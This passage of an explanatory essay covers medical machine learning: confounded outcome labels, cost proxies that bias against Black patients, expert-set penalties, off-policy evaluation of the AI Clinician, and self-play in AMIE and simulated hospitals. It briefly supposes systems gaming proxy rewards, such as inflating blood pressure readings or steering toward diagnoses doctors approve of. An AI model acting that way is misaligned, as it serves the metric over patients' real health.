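A system trained on outcomes can also learn something false and dangerous. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One model, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

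Suppose 5 percent of patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, but 20 percent would die at home. The training data contain only the 5 percent. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would remove the very treatment that made these patients look safe. The model estimated

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care})$$

whereas the hospital needed to know

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, treated at home})$$

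More data from the same hospitals would not have helped, because it would have recorded the same treatment. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen under usual care, but not for a doctor deciding on treatment.

People noticed the mistake because they could read the rule. The most accurate model, a neural network, had presumably learned the same thing. The team could have corrected how it handled asthma, but they had no good way to find any other mistakes. If pregnant women also received more intensive care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose a simpler, less accurate model for use with patients.

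Caruana and colleagues later showed that a readable model need not be less accurate. Theirs gives each patient a score by adding up separate contributions:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, each $f_j$ is the contribution of one fact about the patient, and each $f_{ij}$ is the contribution of a pair of facts. A total score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10 percent. If a high fever adds 1 to that score, the risk rises to about 23 percent. A doctor can look at a graph of each contribution and change one without retraining the rest.

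On data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, this model was slightly more accurate than the other methods tested, including two that are hard to interpret. It also learned that asthma lowers the risk, and doctors could remove asthma's contribution to the predicted risk or make it positive. The data don't show how large a positive contribution should be, so doctors have to set it using other knowledge.

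In the model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed either pattern. The asthma rule was easy to catch because it contradicted what doctors know, but expert review is less reliable when a false pattern sounds plausible.

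### Medical spending as a measure of need

An outcome label can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. American health systems use commercial programs to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used program that predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year. Its makers used cost as a proxy for medical need, which seems reasonable at first because sick people usually need more care.

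But the hospital's Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely reasons include difficulty getting care, distrust of doctors and discrimination. As a result, a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where patients automatically qualified for help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. With equal access for equally sick people, the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

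Checking the program only against its own label would not have revealed this problem, because the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. It also did not use race as an input. The researchers found the problem because they could compare the program's scores with diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results.

To see how much the label mattered, they trained three new models on the same information and looked at the 3 percent of patients whom each ranked as highest risk:

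| Label the model learned to predict | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of active chronic illnesses in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified expensive patients and sick patients reasonably well, but the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled when the label changed from cost to illness.

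Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer to fix the program. They kept its inputs and training method but changed the label from cost to an index that combined cost and health. In the manufacturer's national data, Black patients originally had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The new label cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

Doctors had already had a chance to correct the program one patient at a time, because it referred people with fairly high scores to their own doctors, who could consider them for extra help. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9 percent. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so doctors weren't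 responsible for the whole shortfall. Still, their decisions removed little of the bias, most of which disappeared when the label was changed.

The new label is also a proxy. If some patients see doctors less often, they may have undiagnosed illnesses, and a count of diagnoses would understate their need.

### Dermatologists who set the penalties

Experts can also influence training by deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) first used an ordinary network to sort skin images into seven diagnoses. It recognised only 61.4 percent of melanomas, the deadliest of these cancers, and often mistook the rest for harmless moles. Dermatologists then set a reward or penalty for each combination of true and predicted diagnosis, and the researchers used these values to train a second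 system by reinforcement learning.

Suppose a reward table for two diagnoses gives $1$ for a correct answer, $-1$ for calling a mole a melanoma, and $-5$ for calling a melanoma a mole. If the chance of melanoma is 30 percent, answering "mole" has an expected reward of $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 5 = -0.8$. Answering "melanoma" has an expected reward of $0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 1 = -0.4$, which is better even though a mole is more likely. With these rewards, the system should answer "melanoma" whenever the chance of melanoma exceeds 25 percent.

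The real table raised the share of melanomas recognised to 79.5 percent and that of basal cell carcinomas, another skin cancer, from 79.4 to 87.1 percent. Average accuracy hardly changed. The researchers also asked 89 dermatologists to diagnose images with and without help from the two systems:

| Dermatologists' working conditions | Correct diagnoses | Melanomas recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 68.0% | 62.4% |
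| Help from the ordinary network | 75.3% | 69.4% |
| Help from the system trained with penalties | 79.9% | 83.9% |

Without help, these specialists missed more than a third of the melanomas. Yet experts from the same profession could say how much worse it is to miss a melanoma than to remove a harmless mole, and using this knowledge made the system more useful. Experts may know how harmful different errors are even when they misjudge individual cases. Training a system with penalties set by experts can use that knowledge without copying their diagnoses.

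Barata and colleagues also achieved the improvement without reinforcement learning, by setting the ordinary network to recommend removal above a risk level chosen by experts. This simpler approach did about as well as reinforcement learning when the choice was between removing and dismissing a growth. When treatment with creams and similar local methods was also an option, it mismanaged 5.2 percent of the cancerous and precancerous growths, compared with 13.4 percent for reinforcement learning and 21.8 percent for the unadjusted network.

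Reinforcement learning did better in a harder task involving people with many moles, where the system could also recommend monitoring. It would have recommended removing 34 of 55 early melanomas and monitoring 11 more, while the ordinary network with the experts' usual risk levels would have recommended removing 14. But it would also have recommended monitoring 42 percent of the harmless growths, which would require a great deal of follow-up. Patients might weigh that burden differently from doctors, but the penalties reflected only the doctors' preferences.

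### Whether doctors turn down better diagnoses

The dermatologists made use of good advice, but a trial with general physicians had a less encouraging result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources, and the rest had only the normal sources. Other doctors, who did not know which group an answer came from, graded the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the suggested next steps.

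Doctors with the chatbot had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the doctors would probably have done much better if they had submitted its answers.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not measure whether the doctors saw the right diagnosis and rejected it. They may have asked the chatbot poor questions, whereas the researchers had carefully refined their instructions to it. The marking scheme rewarded complete written reasoning, so a chatbot that filled in every part of the form may have gained points over a busy doctor who left parts blank. Doctors had also selected and summarised the facts of each case beforehand, which is a large part of the work in a real clinic.

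Later trials show that doctors can benefit from AI advice, at least in some settings:

- In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five cases. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026).
- In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors named the right illness among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with AI help and 62.3 percent without it.
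- In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a radiology experiment, the format of the advice made a large difference. Neither the model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses gave a clear improvement.

Records from ordinary practice show how often doctors depart from AI advice, but not whether they are right to do so. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026) describes 102,059 online consultations in which doctors could see a program's suggestions. They chose its top diagnosis in 60.9 percent of cases and a diagnosis from its list in 84.2 percent. Without an independent diagnosis for each patient, we can't tell how often doctors who chose differently were mistaken and how often they corrected the program.

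All of this evidence concerns how doctors use a finished system. GPT-4 did not learn from the doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues, so their choices could not make it worse. But if a company used doctors' acceptance as a reward, training would steer the system away from correct diagnoses that doctors reject, as it steered the Spanish tutor away from the strange course. The existing trials make this a reasonable worry, but they do not measure how often it would happen.

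The same trial gives a reason not to dismiss doctors as raters. The raters who gave GPT-4 its 92 percent were also doctors, but they had an agreed marking scheme and more time for each case. Doctors could also rate a diagnosis in hindsight, as in the shopping experiment, after a biopsy, an operation or the patient's recovery has shown what was wrong.

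## Medical treatment and simulated patients: substitutes for self-play

The pneumonia model treated asthma as protective because its records showed patients only under the care they had received. A system that recommends treatments has the same problem with every decision. Comparing two doses for a patient requires the outcome under each, but the patient's record contains only the outcome of the dose given.

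AlphaGo Zero could learn where an alternative move led by playing it. The rules of Go determined the next position, a lost game hurt nobody, and every game soon had a winner. By contrast, nobody can write exact rules for how a patient's body will respond to a drug, and a program that learned by prescribing at random would kill people. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) add that the outcomes doctors care about are sparse, delayed and hard to specify as a reward.

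Developers have tried two substitutes for this kind of practice: learning from records of past treatment, and practising on simulated patients.

### The AI Clinician

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. If blood pressure stays dangerously low, the patient is in septic shock. More than 40 percent of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors raise the pressure with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they still disagree about how much of each to give.

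In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Matthieu Komorowski's team at Imperial College London tried to learn the doses from patient records. They divided the stays of 17,083 intensive-care patients from Boston hospitals into four-hour blocks. A clustering program then grouped blocks with similar patient measurements into 750 states. Each action was one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

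For each state and dose, the researchers estimated from the records how often patients moved to each other state. This table took the place of the rules of Go. In simplified form, the value of giving dose $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

where $P$ is the estimated chance of moving to state $s'$ and $V(s')$ is the expected final reward from there. A state with an 80 percent chance of survival is worth $0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 100 = 60$, and one with a 50 percent chance is worth 0. A dose that leads to each of them half the time is therefore worth 30. The computer picks the most valuable dose in every state, recalculates the values, and repeats until no choice changes.

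The finished policy recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors had given. Komorowski's team estimated that its expected reward was higher than that of the doctors' policy. In records from other American hospitals, patients died least often when the doses they received matched the policy's recommendations.

The team had a good reason to reward survival. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) cites trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse survival. Experienced doctors warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good", which a system rewarded for blood pressure would learn to do.

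### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

The usual way to find out whether a new treatment policy works is to use it on some patients and compare them with others. Off-policy evaluation tries to answer the question from records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. It counts a past patient more heavily if the new policy would have been likely to choose the treatment that the patient got, and less heavily if the doctors chose it often. Patient $i$ gets the weight

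$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that each policy gives the treatment $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the product runs over all the decisions in that patient's stay. The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' results, $\sum_i w_i R_i / \sum_i w_i$.

Suppose 1,000 similar patients each needed one treatment decision. Doctors gave the usual treatment to 980 of them and a rare one to 20, or 2 percent. A new policy would give the rare treatment 90 percent of the time.

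| Treatment | Patients | Survivors | Doctors' probability | New policy's probability | Weight of each patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 980 | 735 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Rare | 20 | 16 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 45 |

The estimated survival rate is 79.5 percent under the new policy and 75.1 percent under the doctors. But the 20 patients who had the rare treatment carry 90 percent of the weight in the first estimate, and each counts as much as 441 of the others. If two more of them had died, the estimate would have been 70.5 percent and the new policy would have looked worse than the doctors.

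The weights also magnify any hidden difference between patients. If doctors reserved the rare treatment for patients who looked sturdy, and the records didn't show this sturdiness, the method would attribute its effects to the treatment.

Real stays involve a series of decisions, which makes the shortage of relevant patients much worse. The average stay in the AI Clinician's data lasted about 14 blocks. If a policy recommends a single dose in each block, and doctors happen to choose that dose half the time, their choices will match the policy throughout a 14-block stay for about one patient in 16,000. The full set of 17,083 patients would contain roughly one such match.

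Komorowski and his colleagues limited this problem by letting the AI Clinician choose only among doses that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of doctors had taken the recommended action. In the other 237 states, at most 5 percent had, so a patient who received the recommended dose there would count at least 20 times over for that decision alone. Komorowski and his colleagues accept the general point that "when the two policies differ, little inference can be drawn".

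This severely limits a learner that is supposed to find what experts have missed. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a person playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. If doctors chose a treatment that rarely, the Boston records would contain one or two patients who had received it. The more a policy departs from what doctors do, the less evidence their records contain about whether it works. The AI Clinician learned from outcomes and didn't need doctors' approval, but their past choices still limited which treatments it could consider.

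*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) attributes the problem to the lack of exploration. A game-playing program can try a move to find out how well it works, but a program that learns from medical records can learn only from the treatments doctors happened to try.

### The dispute over its results

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) warned of these problems in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, five months before the AI Clinician paper appeared. The causes they listed included estimates based on few patients, summaries that omit important parts of a patient's history, and hidden differences between patients. Komorowski and two of the AI Clinician's other developers co-wrote the paper, so the two sides agreed on more than the later argument might suggest.

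Hidden differences between patients could explain the finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations. A doctor who gives far more than the usual dose is often treating someone who is already dying. Such patients would die more often whether or not the recommended dose was right for them.

The sharpest criticism of the AI Clinician came from Jeter and colleagues (2019). They trained their own version on data from 5,366 patients and also scored a policy of never giving any drugs. In most repetitions, this zero-drug policy scored higher than the doctors. No doctor believes that leaving septic shock untreated is best, so the scoring method must have been wrong.

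Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method excludes every patient who received a drug, so it evaluates the zero-drug policy only on the healthiest. Suppose 30 of 100 patients are mildly ill and receive no drugs, and 28 of them survive. The other 70 are severely ill and all receive drugs, and 49 survive. The doctors' survival rate is 77 percent, while the estimate for never treating anyone is 28 out of 30, or 93 percent. The estimate leaves out severe cases entirely because none went untreated, so the method has none to give extra weight to.

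According to the reply, the AI Clinician can't have benefited in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. A policy that owed its score to healthy, untreated patients would mostly recommend no treatment. This answers that one objection but doesn't show that the estimate is right, since patients whose doctors happened to follow the policy could be unusual in other ways.

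The team also tested their table of state changes by generating 2.5 million virtual patients. Predicted mortality was 22.47 percent, and actual mortality was 22.5 percent. But the virtual patients received doses according to the doctors' policy, so the match is evidence about the table only for states and doses that were common in the doctors' treatment. It provides very little evidence about the doses on which the AI Clinician and the doctors disagree.

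### What doctors did with its advice

Later experiments tested how doctors used the AI Clinician's recommendations. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluids and vasopressors for patients from past records. Seeing the AI's suggested doses changed what they prescribed, but adding a simple explanation had no further effect. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 clinicians used a system based on the AI Clinician and often followed part of a recommendation while rejecting or postponing the rest.

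Doctors who reject a suggested dose, like those who rejected a program's diagnoses, may be protecting the patient or turning down a better treatment. The dosing experiments can't show which, because the patients' treatment was long over and nobody received the suggested doses.

Trials on current patients are still small. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists an observational study by Imperial College with an expected 15 participants. A second study, Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, runs the system in real time and has senior intensive-care doctors evaluate it, with 64 participants, including both doctors and patients. Studies of this size can reveal doses that doctors consider dangerous, but they are far too small to detect a difference in deaths. In 2019 the developers described the AI Clinician as nowhere near ready to direct treatment.

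The OVISS study applied reinforcement learning to the records to answer a narrower question, when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor. It found fewer deaths in hospital when the drug was started earlier. Guidelines are vague about the timing because no randomised trial has identified the best time, according to CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*. OVISS gives researchers a specific rule to test in such a trial, and a rule about one drug is much easier to test than a policy with 750 states.

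### AMIE's practice consultations

A system can try anything on simulated patients without harming anyone. Google built AMIE, a language model for medical consultations, partly this way. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) call the method self-play in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, and AMIE does play every part.

Each simulated consultation starts with a disease. A search engine retrieves 60 passages about who gets the disease, its symptoms and how doctors manage it. AMIE uses these passages to write a vignette, a short description of an invented patient. One copy of AMIE then plays the patient and answers questions according to the vignette, while another plays a doctor who has not seen it. A third copy, the moderator, decides when the consultation is over.

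A fourth copy, the critic, knows the correct diagnosis and comments on the doctor's performance. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) prints the critic's instructions, under which the doctor should be empathetic, ask no more than one or two questions at a time, and ask enough to identify at least two likely diagnoses. The doctor then repeats the consultation from the beginning with the critic's advice. After two rounds, the software discards consultations in which the doctor failed to reach an accurate diagnosis, and AMIE trains on the rest by learning to predict the next turn. The new version writes the next set of consultations.

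Each cycle produced 11,686 consultations covering 5,230 conditions. AMIE also trained on examination questions, doctors' summaries of medical notes and 89,027 transcripts of real visits.

In Go self-play, the rules determine the winner whatever the players believe. But AMIE succeeds in its practice when it names the disease from which the vignette was written, and the vignette depends on what people have written about that disease. Suppose most web pages describe heart attacks as chest pain, although some patients feel only nausea. Few of the invented patients will have nausea alone, so a doctor who ignores nausea will still get nearly every case right. More practice would make AMIE better at recognising heart attacks as people describe them, but would also repeat the emphasis on chest pain that misled emergency doctors.

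The same network plays the patient, the doctor and the critic, so all three share its mistakes. KataGo's self-play had the same problem because both players misjudged rings of stones. The rules of Go could expose that error once an attacker exploited it, but a simulated consultation has no independent check on whether a real patient would have had those symptoms.

Tu and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's improvement was limited by how well they could put into words what makes a good consultation. They also warn that AMIE could repeat biases from real conversations, citing research in which doctors communicated less attentively with Black patients.

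### AMIE with actors and with real patients

Tu and colleagues tested the trained system, AMIE, in 159 scenarios in which trained actors in Canada and India played patients. For each scenario, an actor had one text conversation with AMIE and one with a primary-care doctor, in random order and without being told which was which. Twenty doctors took part, and specialists judged the results.

AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', whether the specialists counted only the first suggestion or the first ten. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including empathy. Its diagnoses were about as good when it worked from the doctors' conversations instead of its own, so its diagnostic advantage came from interpreting the answers, not from asking better questions.

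The text format favoured AMIE because doctors rarely take a history by typing and AMIE's longer replies may have seemed more caring. In separate tests, AMIE did worse with simulated patients who had little English.

It is also hard to tell how much the practice consultations contributed. Tu and colleagues found that these consultations improved after the critic's advice, but that finding is based on a model's ratings of the practice consultations, not of the finished system's diagnoses.

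We can learn even less about self-play from the study with real patients, because it used a different system that was also called AMIE. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on Google's general Gemini 2.5 models with no additional medical training. The team used doctors' feedback and conversations with simulated patients to refine the system's instructions, but did not change the network.

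One hundred patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor supervised every conversation and never had to stop one, but in one case corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. Eight weeks later, three doctors established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90 percent of the 98 cases analysed, among the first three in 75 percent, and first in 56 percent.

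Specialists who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as those of the clinic's doctors, but found the doctors' plans more practical and better value, perhaps because the doctors knew what their clinic could arrange. The doctors' judgments weren't entirely independent of AMIE's, since they received its conversation and list of diagnoses before the appointment. In 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so the standard for judging AMIE was another doctor's opinion.

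These are good results for a model without medical training of its own. They suggest that much of the ability can come from general training on human text, without thousands of practice consultations.

### A simulated hospital

*Agent Hospital* (Li, 2024) extends the simulation to an entire hospital, from the first symptoms to the treatment plan. Language models play the patients and staff. When a doctor makes a mistake, it compares its answer with the correct one and writes down a general principle. If the principle passes a check, the system stores it and shows it to the doctor when a similar patient arrives. The network never changes. After about ten thousand simulated patients, the doctor correctly answered 93 percent of a set of examination questions on respiratory disease.

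People supplied the correct answers here too. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) explains that the patient records come from medical knowledge and established principles, and that people checked them by hand.

*OpenHospital* (2026) reports that the doctors in a newer system of this kind improved their diagnostic accuracy from 48.1 to 57.3 percent over 22 batches of patients and ordered fewer unnecessary tests. Their treatment plans' agreement with the reference plans rose less, from 58.5 to 61.5 percent. A doctor who found a better treatment than the reference would lose marks under this measure.

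Practice also depends on how well the simulated patients respond. *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution* (2024) reports that they sometimes respond inappropriately to unfamiliar questions. An AI doctor might discover something new by asking unusual questions, but those are the questions most likely to get misleading replies. A survey, *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), cautions that success on simulated cases does not show that a system works in a clinic.

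### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Simulated cases have a second use, as an examination. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses a patient by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
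| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

On the hard cases, the physicians could use textbooks and online references. Without these references, they scored 22 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains the procedure. The doctor or program starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A language model with the full case reveals a finding only when asked, and invents a plausible result for any test the published case doesn't mention. A second model compares the final diagnosis with the published one, using a marking scheme that physicians wrote. Physicians reviewed 508 of the first model's replies, flagged only eight as possible problems, and found none that gave the diagnosis away.

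박 (2026) points out in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that the physicians were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals usually refer the hardest cases to specialists or a team. The results are still strong evidence of diagnostic ability, and the lead on ordinary emergency cases matters more for most patients than the lead on rare diseases.

MAI-DxO relies on human knowledge, so its results are not evidence about training without people. It organises existing language models, which were trained on human writing, into a panel of five imaginary doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, watch costs and check for errors. Nori and colleagues designed the panel with physicians, without trial and error on real or simulated patients. In their 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 model was right in 78.6 percent of cases alone and 79.9 percent as part of the panel,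 which spent less than a third as much on tests and visits. Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model, and the panel mainly saved money.

Microsoft plans to try MAI-DxO on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which also tested AMIE, and to compare its assessments with those physicians make independently.
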